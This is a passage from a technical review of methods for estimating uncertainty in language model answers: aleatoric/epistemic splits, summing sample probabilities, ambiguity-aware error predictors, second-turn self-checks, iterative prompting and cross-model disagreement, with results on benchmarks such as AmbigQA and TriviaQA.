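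An ensemble of four different models did not solve the problem. Its epistemic term predicted errors less accurately than the residual term, with an AUROC of 0.67 compared with 0.71 on the passages, and 0.54 compared with 0.72 on AmbigQA.

Taparia, Senanayake and colleagues (2026) got an even weaker result from a different three-way split of uncertainty in *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs*. They measure input ambiguity by rephrasing the question, knowledge gaps by comparing five fine-tuned copies of a model, and decoding randomness by sampling repeatedly. The three scores overlap and don't add up to a total. On trivia questions, the knowledge-gap score predicted errors no better than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.50 for both Llama 3 8B and Gemma 3 27B. The input-ambiguity score reached 0.71 and 0.76, respectively.

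Its name is also misleading. The researchers ask for paraphrases with the same meaning as the original, so none of them resolves an ambiguity. One example question is which Lloyd Webber musical opened in the United States on 10 December 1993. If a model's answer to such a specific question changes with the wording, the cause is more likely to be the model's lack of knowledge than ambiguity in the question.

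The criticism of the earlier methods is therefore correct, since Hou and colleagues' "epistemic" term includes legitimate variety among answers. But Vashurin and colleagues' new "residual aleatoric" estimate includes the model's ignorance. A low specification score is a reason not to ask the user for clarification, but the system still needs another way to decide whether to answer or look the answer up.

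None of these experiments tests this directly, because they compare underspecified inputs with clear ones and don't include a separate group of clear questions with several correct answers.

The specification term may also partly measure the models' lack of knowledge. The clarifier should leave clear questions unchanged, yet the Gemma 4 E2B ensemble's accuracy on clear AmbigQA questions rose from 23% to 33% with the clarified versions. GPT-5.6 Luna, a much stronger model, may have added facts that served as hints. If hints change the answers of models that don't know the answer, they raise the specification score. That would help explain why, for the four different models, this score predicted errors on clear AmbigQA questions as well as the residual term did (0.72 for both).

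Vashurin and colleagues tested how well the epistemic term recognises unfamiliar inputs, its usual task, using images and recorded music but not text. They argue it is unclear what would be unfamiliar to a language model whose vast training text is secret. In the image test, they compared ordinary photographs with a set that includes drawings and other artwork, and hid part of every picture. With the smallest hidden area, the epistemic and residual terms of 20 image classifiers did equally well, each with an AUROC of 0.86. The epistemic term had a clear advantage only with the largest hidden area, where it scored 0.64 and the residual term scored 0.46.

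### The dispute over two categories

Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci argue more broadly in *Position* that the division into aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty does not suit models that converse with people. They begin with conflicting definitions. If someone fits a straight line to data that follow a curve, some error remains however much data they collect. Some researchers call this error aleatoric because no straight line could do better, while others call it epistemic because a curve could.

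*Position* also cites experiments by Mucsányi and colleagues in which estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty overlapped, as they did in the three-term experiments. For image classifiers, the rank correlation between the two ranged from 0.8 to 0.999. The aleatoric estimates were also about as good as the epistemic ones at recognising unfamiliar images, a task that is supposed to depend on epistemic uncertainty.

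The main objection to separating aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty is that the label can change during a conversation. Suppose a user asks when the first Harry Potter film came out but doesn't mention a country. No model can remove the uncertainty from this text alone, so it seems aleatoric. But the chatbot can ask which country the user means, which makes the uncertainty reducible and hence epistemic. If the user doesn't know either, perhaps because the question came from a quiz, the uncertainty becomes irreducible again. On this view, which goes back to work on engineering risks, the label depends only on which uncertainties someone intends to reduce.

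Sale and colleagues replied in May 2026 with a paper whose title calls the dichotomy "meaningful and indispensable". As Vashurin and colleagues summarise the paper, the distinction depends on the information available in a given setting, including whether the user can clarify an ambiguous prompt. The three-term decomposition, which two of the paper's four authors also worked on, puts this reply into mathematical form. Specification uncertainty is aleatoric given the question as written and disappears given the user's intent. When the user names a country, the chatbot receives a new input, but the uncertainty given the old input does not change. *What Uncertainties Do We Need for Dynamical Systems?* (2026) makes a similar point about models of processes that change over time, where the label depends on the task and the modelling assumptions.

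This reply resolves the Harry Potter case, provided that researchers say which information they hold fixed and how someone could get more. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves that some uncertainty isn't aleatoric and can't be reduced by any amount of the kind of data a model will meet in use, but can be removed by a single observation from another source. Uncertainty about which of two unpublished novels an author finished first might be an example, since more published text wouldn't settle it but one phone call to the author would.

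The proof constructs a case with two equally likely possibilities, where the mutual information stays at log 2 no matter how much of the usual data is added. So two common definitions of epistemic uncertainty, as mutual information and as the uncertainty that disappears with more training data, can't both hold in general. Describing it as uncertainty that a better model would not have doesn't specify where that model would get its knowledge.

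*Position* accepts that "aleatoric" and "epistemic" still convey the rough intention behind a method and remain useful in training, for instance when choosing which new examples to collect. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* objects that the two words allow for only two concepts, while researchers need many more. Two are too few for a system that answers questions, because "aleatoric" covers both questions that need clarification, such as one that doesn't specify which civil war the user means, and questions with several acceptable answers, such as a request to name a desert animal.

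Even a reliable measure of specification uncertainty wouldn't fully determine when a chatbot should ask for clarification. Asking too many questions drives people away, but a chatbot that never asks must either guess or give a long answer that covers every reading. *Position* treats the right balance as an open problem in conversation design.

### Having a second model diagnose the cause

All these scores measure only how much the sampled answers differ. The answers often also contain reasons, which can show why they differ. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (Nan, He and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of asking who was prime minister of Canada in 1920. Some answers name Robert Borden, noting that he served until July, while others name Arthur Meighen, noting that he took office in July. Evidently the answers differ because the question doesn't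 say when in 1920, not because the model lacks the facts.

The method draws ten answers and continues only if their entropy is above 0.89. A second model, OpenAI's o1-mini, then receives the question and all ten answers. The prompt presents them as the answers of a fictional person called Tom, because earlier work suggested that models judge others' answers more reliably than their own. The second model attributes the disagreement to an ambiguous question, a knowledge gap or both. If there is a knowledge gap, it also names the missing fact or concept.

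Tomov and colleagues' impossibility result doesn't apply to the second model, because it reads the question and the reasons. It could in principle recognise that "camel" and "scorpion" are both good answers to "Name a desert animal."

Nan and colleagues had no correct labels to compare the diagnoses with. Instead, they clarified each question and measured how much the entropy of the answers fell:

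| Diagnosis | Llama 3 8B, AmbigQA | GPT-3.5, AmbigQA | Llama 3 8B, science questions | GPT-3.5, science questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous question | 37% | 42% | 67% | 28% |
| Both | 28% | 32% | 54% | 24% |
| Knowledge gap | 24% | 30% | 52% | 24% |

This order is expected, since clarification should help most when the question is unclear. The order was the same when Llama 3 8B diagnosed its own answers. But entropy also fell by a quarter to a half for most of the supposed knowledge gaps, and for GPT-3.5 on science questions the diagnosis made almost no difference. Many of the diagnoses may be wrong, or the clarifications may have contained hints.

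The researchers also tested whether the second model could identify the missing knowledge. They searched the web for each concept it identified and added a short explanation to the question. On difficult physics questions where the answers had varied, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 30% to 72%, while Llama 3 8B's rose only from 28% to 35%. Some of the remaining errors came from faulty calculations, which an explanation of the concept couldn't fix. The main comparison is with the question alone, so it doesn't show how much a web search would have helped without the diagnosis.

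The entropy threshold misses ambiguous questions that a model always interprets the same way. If a model is asked who won the civil war and always answers about the American one, its entropy is zero, so the second model never receives the question. Clarified versions of the question would reveal the other readings, because generating them doesn't require the model's first answers to differ.

The possible diagnoses don't include a question with several correct answers. If a well-informed model names different desert animals, the second model has to attribute the variation to an unclear question, gaps in the first model's knowledge, or both. The first diagnosis would lead the system to ask the user a needless question, and the second would lead it to look up information the first model already had.

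## Correcting the score for several valid answers

Rewording a question can show whether the user needs to clarify it, but a detector can still flag correct answers when a clear question has several. Two methods from 2026 try to correct the uncertainty score without changing the model. One adds up the probabilities of the sampled answers, and the other estimates how ambiguous the question is and uses that estimate to interpret the score. An older alternative is to ask the model in a second turn whether its answer is correct.

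### Adding up the sampled answers

When a model divides its probability among several correct answers, each one has a low probability but their total is still high. Wang and colleagues therefore propose *Semantic Confidence Aggregation*, which adds the probabilities together. It draws 20 answers to a question, sorts them into meaning classes, and computes a total for each class C:

P(C) = sum of p(s) over all samples s in C

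Here p(s) is the probability that the model assigns to the exact wording of a sample. The confidence score is the sum of P(C) over all classes for which P(C) exceeds a threshold τ. The threshold should exclude stray answers, but in the researchers' tests, a threshold of zero worked about as well as one tuned on a fifth of the questions. With a threshold of zero, the meaning classes have no effect, because the score is the sum of the 20 sample probabilities.

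The result depends on whether a repeated answer is counted each time it appears. Wang and colleagues must be counting every repeat, because they note that their totals can exceed 1, which would be impossible if each wording counted only once. For Llama 3.1 70B, about 10% of individual classes reached 1 or more.

A wording with probability p makes up, on average, a share p of the 20 samples, and each of those samples adds p to the total. The expected score is therefore

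20 × (p₁² + p₂² + …)

The part in brackets is the chance that two random samples have identical wording, so the score is another measure of agreement. The score is 20 for a model that always gives the same answer and 20/k for one that spreads its answers evenly over k valid ones. A consistency score shrinks by the same factor, from 1 to 1/k. Counted this way, the sum still penalises a model for giving several valid answers.

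The painkiller questions show the difference that repeats make. These figures assume that each answer has only one wording and that the model's probabilities match the shares of the samples:

| | Tylenol ingredient | Headache drug | Aleve ingredient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct samples | 18 of 20 | 18 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Consistency of the most common answer | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Sum, counting every sample | 16.4 | 9.2 | 9.2 |
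| Sum, counting each answer once | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

With repeats, the headache question still looks much less certain than the Tylenol question, and it gets the same score as the Aleve question, where the top answer is wrong. Counting each answer once would treat the Tylenol and headache questions alike, as intended, but it would also give the Aleve question the maximum score. No adjustment to the sum can avoid this, because Tomov and colleagues' proof covers every score that uses only the answer distribution.

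Differences in wording also lower the sum. In the earlier example about the capital of France, a model gave Paris 95% of its probability, divided among three wordings. The expected sum is 7.3, but it would be 18.1 if the model always wrote just "Paris". The method therefore suits short answers better than full sentences.

### Why some sums need a threshold

Wang and colleagues also tried two variants. One rescales the class totals to sum to 1, and the other uses each class's share of the samples instead of probabilities. Without a threshold, both give every question a score of 1, because the shares of all the classes always sum to 1. The score therefore can't rank the questions, and the AUROC was 0.5 on every model.

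Counting only the classes above a threshold makes the score vary again. For shares of samples, the best threshold on Llama 3.1 70B was 0.25. The headache question then scores 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.9, the same as the Tylenol question. The method was meant to make this correction, although the Aleve question also scores 0.9. But if a model spreads its answers evenly over four or more valid ones, no class exceeds 0.25 and the score is zero, the worst possible.

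The best threshold for rescaled totals was 0.5. At most one class can hold more than half of the total, so this version no longer adds classes together. On pooled MACE questions with one, two, four or six correct answers, the two variants had AUROCs of 0.730 and 0.705, both lower than the 0.753 for ordinary consistency.

### A small gain, mostly from something else

The original sum did better, with an AUROC of 0.767 on the same mixture. It puts roughly 14 more of every 1,000 pairs of right and wrong answers in the correct order than consistency does. The paper's significance test indicates that this gain is more than chance, but it is small for a method designed specifically for such questions.

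Results for other models suggest that much of the gain has little to do with having several correct answers. In each cell of this table, the first AUROC is for single-answer questions and the second is for the full mixture. The last column is for a second-turn check, which uses the probability that the model replies "True" when asked whether its answer is correct.

| Model | Consistency | Sum of probabilities | Second-turn check |
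|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.784 → 0.753 | 0.802 → 0.771 | 0.762 → 0.710 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.786 → 0.752 | 0.826 → 0.771 | 0.782 → 0.751 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.753 → 0.713 | 0.791 → 0.738 | 0.790 → 0.770 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.782 → 0.758 | 0.820 → 0.784 | 0.813 → 0.763 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.815 → 0.770 | 0.816 → 0.778 | 0.759 → 0.685 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.802 → 0.753 | 0.805 → 0.767 | 0.729 → 0.667 |
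| Average | 0.787 → 0.750 | 0.810 → 0.768 | 0.773 → 0.724 |

The sum beats consistency on every model. On the four Qwen models, it is already ahead on single-answer questions, and its lead stays the same or shrinks when multi-answer questions are added. The lead was expected to grow, but it does so only on the two Llama models. Averaged over all six models, adding multi-answer questions lowers the sum's performance by 0.042 and consistency's by 0.037.

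Summing probabilities may have an advantage over consistency because it distinguishes more finely between answers. Twenty samples allow only 20 possible consistency scores, so many answers tie, while sums of probabilities rarely do. But consistency did better for Llama 3.1 70B on 500 questions from Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, with an AUROC of 0.780 compared with 0.756 for the sum.

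### When a sum rewards falsehoods

Counting each answer once would remove the penalty for knowing several answers, but it could also hide the model's uncertainty. Suppose the model in the earlier sotorasib example gives the right target and the wrong one a probability of 0.5 each. These probabilities add up to 1, so the model seems completely certain even though its answer is arbitrary.

Such a sum would detect ignorance mainly when a model spreads its probability over so many guesses that 20 samples cover only a small part of it. It would then also flag questions with very many correct answers. If a model is equally likely to name any of 50 desert animals, 20 samples cover only about a third of the total probability on average. Wang and colleagues report no results for this version.

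The version they did test gives its highest scores to answers that the model repeats, including false ones. Recent models still repeat false answers. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) put 99 trivia questions to DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5, then drew three more answers to each question. DeepSeek Flash got nine questions wrong and repeated the error in all three extra answers on four of them. Sonnet 5 got eight wrong and did the same on two. Adding up probabilities wouldn't catch these six repeated errors.

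### Separate predictors for clear and ambiguous questions

The question itself might show whether it has several valid answers, even if the score can't. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos, 2026) reports that semantic entropy tracked the error rate closely on questions with little ambiguity, but that on ambiguous questions the error rate was similar whether entropy was low or high. A system that could identify ambiguous questions could largely ignore entropy for those and rely on it for the rest.

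Many of the ambiguous questions are underspecified, unlike a request to name a desert animal. For example, "What is it called when you mix up the letters of a word?" could be about anagrams or dyslexia. The researchers accept an answer that matches any listed reading, so they grade these like multi-answer questions, although a real system might do better to ask the user what they meant.

The baseline is a small neural network, trained on graded answers, that predicts errors from one or more uncertainty scores. A second network estimates the probability *a* that the question is ambiguous. Staliūnaitė and colleagues combine the networks in two ways.

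In the *gated experts* model, one network predicts errors on clear questions and another on ambiguous ones. The system mixes their predictions in proportion to a:

prediction = (1 − a) × clear-question prediction + a × ambiguous-question prediction

Both networks predict the log-odds of an error. For an answer with high entropy, the clear-question network might predict log-odds of 2, an 88% chance of error, while the ambiguous-question network might predict 0, a 50% chance. If a, the weight on the ambiguous-question network, is 0.5, the mixture is 1, or 73%. If a is 0.9, the mixture is 0.2, or 55%. The same entropy therefore leads to a lower predicted chance of error when the question looks more ambiguous.

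The other approach keeps a single predictor and adds an ambiguity penalty:

rejection score = −c + λa

Here c is higher for answers that are more likely to be right, and λ sets the size of the penalty. A positive λ makes the system reject more answers to ambiguous questions, and a negative λ makes it reject fewer. The right sign depends on the data. All five models in the study were less accurate on the ambiguous questions in AmbigQA, so a penalty makes sense there. In the desert animals example, a penalty would make things worse because the uncertainty score is already too high.

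### Why estimated ambiguity beats the true labels

With Qwen3 14B, both approaches made semantic entropy considerably better at predicting errors. The researchers tried each with the estimated ambiguity and with the actual ambiguity labels from the dataset. The PRRs were:

| | AmbigQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy alone | 0.421 | 0.641 |
| Separate predictors, estimated ambiguity | 0.513 | 0.759 |
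| Separate predictors, ambiguity labels | 0.471 | 0.673 |
| Penalty, estimated ambiguity | 0.508 | 0.761 |
| Penalty, ambiguity labels | 0.446 | 0.671 |

Oddly, the ambiguity estimates helped more than the labels they were supposed to predict, even though they aren't very good estimates. For Qwen3 14B, the AUROC for telling ambiguous questions from clear ones was 0.73 on AmbigQA and 0.62 on TriviaQA, and the other models did about as well. Staliūnaitė and colleagues suggest that a probability is more useful than a yes-or-no label.

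It seems more likely that the estimates contain other information about whether the answer is right. On the clear AmbigQA questions alone, separate predictors raised the PRR from 0.538 to 0.594 when they used estimated ambiguity, but left it at 0.538 when they used the labels. Knowing that a question is clear can't help rank answers when every question in the group is clear, so something else must have improved the ranking.

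The ambiguity network may receive more information than the error predictor. The paper describes the network's inputs inconsistently, but they seem to include several uncertainty scores, statistics about the meaning classes and perhaps the model's internal states. The error predictor in this comparison receives only semantic entropy. When it received all the uncertainty scores, the gain from separate predictors shrank to 0.016 on AmbigQA and 0.008 on TriviaQA. A score based on iterative prompting rose from 0.20 to 0.57 on TriviaQA with estimated ambiguity but stayed at 0.20 with the labels.

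The gains from the labels, 0.05 on AmbigQA and 0.03 on TriviaQA, are therefore a better guide to what ambiguity itself contributes. (The TriviaQA labels come from a language model, so errors in them may hide part of the effect.)

The paper's example has the same problem. "How many levels are there in Pac-Man?" has two accepted answers: 256, the total, and 21, the number before the difficulty stops rising. The predicted chance of error was 73.8% from semantic entropy alone and 0.0% with the ambiguity penalty. For a question about the number of lines in a sonnet, which has one answer, the adjusted prediction was 1.2%. But the estimated ambiguity was 0.53 for Pac-Man and 0.44 for the sonnet, a difference too small to be a good reason for treating the two questions differently. A predicted error chance of 0.0% is also far too low for any question.

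The improvement for Qwen3 14B is also larger than for most other models. On AmbigQA, separate predictors left the PRR of semantic entropy almost unchanged for two models trained to give more varied answers (0.459 to 0.457 and 0.545 to 0.542). For Llama 3.1 8B, the AUROC rose from 0.780 to 0.781. Of these other models, only A²Search 7B, which its developers trained to handle ambiguous questions, showed a substantial improvement, from 0.488 to 0.555.

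All these figures may be somewhat optimistic, because the researchers tuned the networks on the same questions they used for the final results, trying up to 15 combinations of network size and learning rate and reporting the best one. The baseline had the same advantage, so this affects the comparison less than the absolute scores. The results also depend on the grading method. An automatic scorer, AlignScore, marked only 33% of Qwen3 14B's AmbigQA answers correct, whereas a language model acting as judge accepted 53%. AlignScore rejected "2001" where the reference answer was "2001 fiscal year", so some of the answers that the predictors learned to flag as errors were essentially correct.

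A third dataset shows how much a reliable ambiguity label could help in the right circumstances. Its yes-or-no questions have conflicting evidence, such as "Were the Middle Ages the Dark Ages?" With the labels, separate predictors raised the PRR of semantic entropy for Qwen3 14B from 0.09 to 0.97. Both "yes" and "no" count as correct for an ambiguous question in this set, so the label alone is enough to know that the model's answer will be right. With estimated ambiguity, separate predictors reached 0.53, but the penalty gave −0.55, much worse than rejecting answers at random. The set has only 234 training and 100 test questions, so these PRR estimates are unreliable.

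### Asking the model to check its answer

A second-turn check avoids the competition between correct answers more directly, because the model judges one answer at a time. Kapikiran, Decker and Runkler (2026), in *Also Smaller Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence*, describe the standard calculation. The model chooses between A for correct and B for incorrect, and the score is

P(True) = p(A) / (p(A) + p(B))

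If the model gives A a probability of 0.6 and B 0.2, the score is 0.75.

Judging answers separately keeps average confidence steadier as the number of correct answers grows. In tests by Wang and colleagues, average confidence rose in some models, as it should when more answers count as correct. Between questions with one correct answer and questions with six, it went from 64% to 70% for GPT-4o and from 70% to 79% for Qwen 2.5 32B, but fell from 53% to 46% for Llama 3.1 8B.

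Although the second-turn check's confidence stayed steady, it ranked answers less well when multi-answer questions joined the mixture. Its AUROC fell by 0.049 on average, more than for consistency or the sum, as the earlier table shows. It was also the weakest of the three on single-answer questions. One reason may be that the wrong answers are harder to reject. The model has to know the date to rule out someone who won the right award in the wrong year. Qwen 2.5 32B was again an exception, as its second-turn check lost only 0.020 and had an AUROC of 0.770, clearly above the sum's 0.738.

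In *Why Don't You Know?*, the stated-confidence method, which ranked last on multi-answer questions, also checks the answer in a second turn, where the model states its confidence as a number. Separating the check from the answer therefore doesn't guarantee that the score will remain reliable when several answers are correct.

Newer models may be better judges of their own answers. On Meyer and colleagues' trivia questions, a second-turn check had an AUROC of 0.920 for DeepSeek Flash and 0.959 for Claude Sonnet 5, compared with 0.765 and 0.790 for agreement with three further samples. The comparison favours the check because agreement with three samples can take only four values. The figures are also rough, since there were only 17 errors in total. Confidence stated together with the answer did about as well as the check (0.956 and 0.937) and needs no second turn. None of these results is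 specific to questions with several correct answers.

Showing the model several candidates can make correct answers compete for probability again. In one method that Kapikiran and colleagues tested, the model is shown up to four of its own answers, labelled A to D, and picks the best. The probability of the chosen letter is used as the confidence. If two candidates are correct, they share the probability, as they do when the model samples answers. This method had the lowest AUROC of all the self-checks in five of six tests.

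Adding an option E, "None of the above", lets the model reject all the candidates. The system treats a low probability for E as a sign of confidence. The rest of the probability is the sum over the other letters, so it doesn't matter how the model divides it among them. For the small model Ministral 3 3B, the AUROC rose from 0.55–0.56 to 0.62–0.68 on three question sets. For GPT-4.1, it rose from 0.51–0.55 to 0.57–0.62. The study compared each answer with a benchmark's reference answer and did not separately examine questions with several correct answers, where this option might help most.

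The most serious weakness of self-checking is that a model may approve its own mistakes. *The Riddle of Reflection* (2025) tested this on Indian riddles, of which Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 39%. The model then approved all of its correct answers and more than 95% of its wrong ones. Used as a detector, these yes-or-no verdicts have an AUROC of only 0.52. The probabilities behind them might have been more informative, since a model can give "yes" a probability of 60% or 99%.

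Small changes to the prompt also affect confidence. Meyer and colleagues kept each answer fixed and either reworded the confidence question without changing its meaning or asked for the chance that the answer was wrong. These changes moved the confidence across a threshold of 0.8 for 4% to 9% of the answers. Repeating a question seems to matter less. In *Not One Belief* (2026), a study of conversations, P(True) hardly changed when the user asked again or agreed with the answer. It changed mainly when the user suggested a different answer.

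### What each method needs

| | Access to the model | Labelled data | Work for each question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of probabilities | Token probabilities | None if there is no threshold | 20 samples |
| Sum of sample shares | Text only | Graded answers for choosing a threshold | 20 samples, plus comparisons of their meanings |
| Ambiguity-aware prediction | Token probabilities and probably internal states | Graded answers and ambiguity labels | 11 answers, several uncertainty scores and two or three small networks |
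| Second-turn check | Probability of the reply, or text only if the system asks repeatedly or requests a number | None | One or more extra calls |

Some of these methods need access that widely used models don't provide. An outside developer can't compute the sum for GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.6, for example, but could still count samples or prompt the model for a verdict. Internal states are available only to people who can run the model themselves, and these states appear to matter for estimating ambiguity. For Llama 3.1 8B on AmbigQA, internal states identified ambiguous questions with AUROCs of 0.71 and 0.73, while none of the uncertainty scores had an AUROC above 0.55.

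The main difficulty with ambiguity-aware prediction is getting labels. AmbigQA has about 10,000 training questions that people have labeled for ambiguity, but few subjects have a similar dataset. A system that has to choose between answering and asking for clarification would also need separate labels for multi-answer and underspecified questions, rather than a single "ambiguous" label.

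## Looking for ignorance with repeated prompts and other models

A model that is guessing which side fought for Charles I can give the same distribution of answers as a model asked to name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War, where both answers are correct. No correction to the score can separate these cases, but a detector can collect more evidence by prompting the same model again with an answer already in the prompt, or by prompting other models.

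### Suggesting an answer to the model

Abbasi Yadkori and colleagues proposed *iterative prompting* in 2024. The detector samples some answers as usual, then adds one of them to the prompt and repeats the question. In the version that Tomov and colleagues tested, the new prompt first states that an answer, such as "Royalists", is possible, and then repeats the question.

A model that has learned the answer should keep giving it, whatever the prompt suggests. If it has learned two valid answers, it should keep giving both in the same proportions as before. If it hasn't learned the answer, its response should depend on what the prompt suggests.

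The score measures this dependence as the mutual information between the first answer and the next one:

I = sum over all pairs (a, b) of p(a, b) × log [p(a, b) / (p(a) × p(b))]

Here p(a, b) is the probability that the model first answers a and then, with a in the prompt, answers b. If the first answer makes no difference to the next, p(a, b) is just p(a) × p(b). Every logarithm is then zero, and so is the score. (The mutual information of an ensemble uses the same mathematics, but measures how much an answer depends on which model gave it.)

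Suppose the model doesn't know which side fought for Charles I. It starts with an even guess, and then repeats whatever the prompt suggests nine times out of ten:

| | Next answer: Royalists | Next answer: Parliamentarians | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer: Royalists | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| First answer: Parliamentarians | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Total | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |

If the two answers were independent, each of the four inner cells would be 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. The score is therefore

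2 × 0.45 × log(0.45/0.25) + 2 × 0.05 × log(0.05/0.25) ≈ 0.53 − 0.16 = 0.37

Now suppose a well-informed model must name one of the two factions, and it names each half the time whatever the prompt suggests. All four cells are 0.25 and the score is zero. Semantic entropy is 0.69 for both questions, so in this ideal case iterative prompting distinguishes them and entropy doesn't. Tomov and colleagues' impossibility proof doesn't rule this out, because the score depends on how the answers change when the prompt changes.

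The ideal case requires a well-informed model to ignore the suggestion. But when the prompt says that "Royalists" is a possible answer, the model might reasonably treat this as a request for a different example. If it switches to the other faction nine times out of ten, the two rows of the table change places and the score is 0.37 again.

A score of zero doesn't prove that the model knows the answer either. A model that makes a new guess each time and ignores the suggestion also gets zero. So does a model that gives the same false answer in every sample, because the detector then has no other answer to put into the prompt.

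### How iterative prompting did in tests

Tomov and colleagues included the method because its inventors designed it for questions with several answers. They drew ten answers to each question. For each suggested answer, they then read off the probability of every sampled answer instead of generating new text, which requires access to the model's token probabilities. These are the concordance values, where 0.5 is guessing:

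| Model | TriviaQA | MAQA | AmbigQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 0.81 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| Gemma 3 12B, instruction-tuned | 0.74 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B, instruction-tuned | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.56 |

Iterative prompting scores almost the same as semantic entropy. On MAQA, where its advantage should be largest, it averages 0.56 and semantic entropy averages 0.55. On AmbigQA, both average 0.61.

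In the Gemma 3 models, the concordance of iterative prompting on MAQA fell from 0.69 for the 1B version to 0.57 for the 27B version, a smaller drop than for semantic entropy. (The paper labels this column only "MI", but its values for the 12B version match those for iterative prompting.) The method may therefore recover a little of the concordance that semantic entropy loses in larger models. But for the instruction-tuned 12B version, its advantage over semantic entropy on MAQA was only 0.01.

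As with entropy, these tests measure how closely a model matches the frequencies in Wikipedia, not how often it is right. Staliūnaitė and colleagues avoided this problem by grading answers as right or wrong, and iterative prompting did worse in their tests of Qwen3 14B. Its PRR was 0.014 on AmbigQA, about the same as rejecting answers at random, and 0.204 on TriviaQA. Semantic entropy did far better on both datasets.

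Having several valid answers can't be the whole reason iterative prompting did badly. On AmbigQA, its PRR with Qwen3 14B was close to zero on both the clear questions (−0.03) and the ambiguous ones (0.02). With Llama 3.1 8B, its PRR was about 0.16 on both groups, while semantic entropy had 0.68 on the clear questions and 0.46 on the ambiguous ones. Iterative prompting was less affected by ambiguity than semantic entropy, but only because it did badly on both groups.

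The results also vary widely between models. On TriviaQA, the PRR was 0.75 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.77 for a version of Qwen3 14B that other researchers had trained to give more varied answers. It was only 0.20 for the ordinary version of Qwen3 14B, possibly because that version repeats itself so often that most questions get a score near zero, which leaves little to rank.

These findings contrast with the original tests, which showed gains mainly on questions with several labels and little benefit on ordinary single-answer questions, according to *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*.

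### Models follow the prompt even when they know better

Tomov and colleagues think the method depends on unrealistic assumptions about how models behave. They point to research on *knowledge conflicts*, in which the prompt contradicts what a model has learned. A model may then follow the prompt even though it would have answered correctly without it. Developers often want this, since a model should use the documents a user gives it, including documents newer than its training data.

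If a model always repeats the suggested answer, its next answer always matches the first, so the mutual information equals the entropy of the first answers. The method then takes more computation than semantic entropy and adds no information. A strong tendency to copy would explain why the two scores are so similar in Tomov and colleagues' experiment.

With partial copying, the score falls in between. A model that has learned both factions but repeats the suggested one nine times out of ten gets 0.37, the same as the model that was guessing about Charles I. The score separates the two cases only if the model that has learned the answers copies sufficiently less often than the one that hasn't.

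Neither study reports how often its models repeated the suggestion, so the explanation is plausible but unproven. It also doesn't obviously account for the Qwen3 14B result. If that model had always copied the suggestion, iterative prompting should have done about as well as semantic entropy, but it did far worse.

### Comparing a model with other models

Asking other models avoids the problem of suggestion, because each model answers the original question without seeing another answer. In *Complementing Self-Consistency*, Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues compare how closely a model's answers match each other with how closely they match other models' answers.

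They rate the similarity of two answers on a scale where 1 means the same meaning. They then compute three numbers:

self-disagreement = 1 − average similarity between two answers from the same model

total = 1 − average similarity between an answer from this model and an answer from another

cross-model term = total − self-disagreement

The cross-model term is large when a model's answers match each other much more than they match the other models' answers. The paper calls disagreement among a single model's answers aleatoric uncertainty and the cross-model term epistemic uncertainty.

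The method's main score measures only the average disagreement between the model and the other models. The score is meant to combine the two kinds of uncertainty, but the model's disagreement with itself cancels out when the terms are added.

The following cases use a similarity of 1 for answers with the same meaning and 0 for all others:

| Question and answers | Similarity within the model | Similarity between models | Cross-model term | Total |
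|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aleve ingredient: this model always says "ibuprofen", the others always say "naproxen" | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Desert animal: this model always says "camel", the others always say "scorpion" | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| One of the two factions: every model alternates evenly | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Which side fought for Charles I: every model guesses evenly | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Aleve ingredient: every model always says "ibuprofen" | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

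The method works best in the first row. The model repeats a false answer, so semantic entropy is zero, but the other models contradict it, which raises the total to its maximum.

The second row has the same scores as the first, although every answer is correct. The scores also don't distinguish the third row from the fourth, even though the models have learned the answer in one and are guessing in the other. In the last row, all the models make the same error, and the method's scores indicate complete certainty.

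The cross-model term can also miss ignorance that the other models' answers could reveal. Suppose one model alternates evenly between naproxen and ibuprofen while the others always give the correct answer, naproxen. Both similarities are 0.5, so the term is zero and all of this model's uncertainty counts as aleatoric.

### Catching errors that one model repeats

Hamidieh and colleagues tested five instruction-tuned models with seven to nine billion parameters: Gemma 2, Granite 3.0, Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen 2.5. They chose models of similar size from different companies so that they would be comparably good but have different gaps in their knowledge. The ten tasks included trivia, school mathematics, translation and summaries, with 100 questions or texts for each. To keep the number of samples equal, they compared ten answers from one model with two answers from each of the five.

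The models' average AUROCs for five of the tasks were:

| Task | Self-disagreement | Cross-model term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that combine several facts) | 0.582 | 0.654 | 0.733 |
| CoQA (conversations about a passage) | 0.659 | 0.774 | 0.800 |
| TriviaQA | 0.774 | 0.600 | 0.817 |
| AmbigQA | 0.716 | 0.520 | 0.753 |
| TruthfulQA (popular misconceptions) | 0.533 | 0.541 | 0.557 |

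The total did better than self-disagreement on average in every task. The largest gain, 0.15, was on HotpotQA, where the models often repeated their mistakes.

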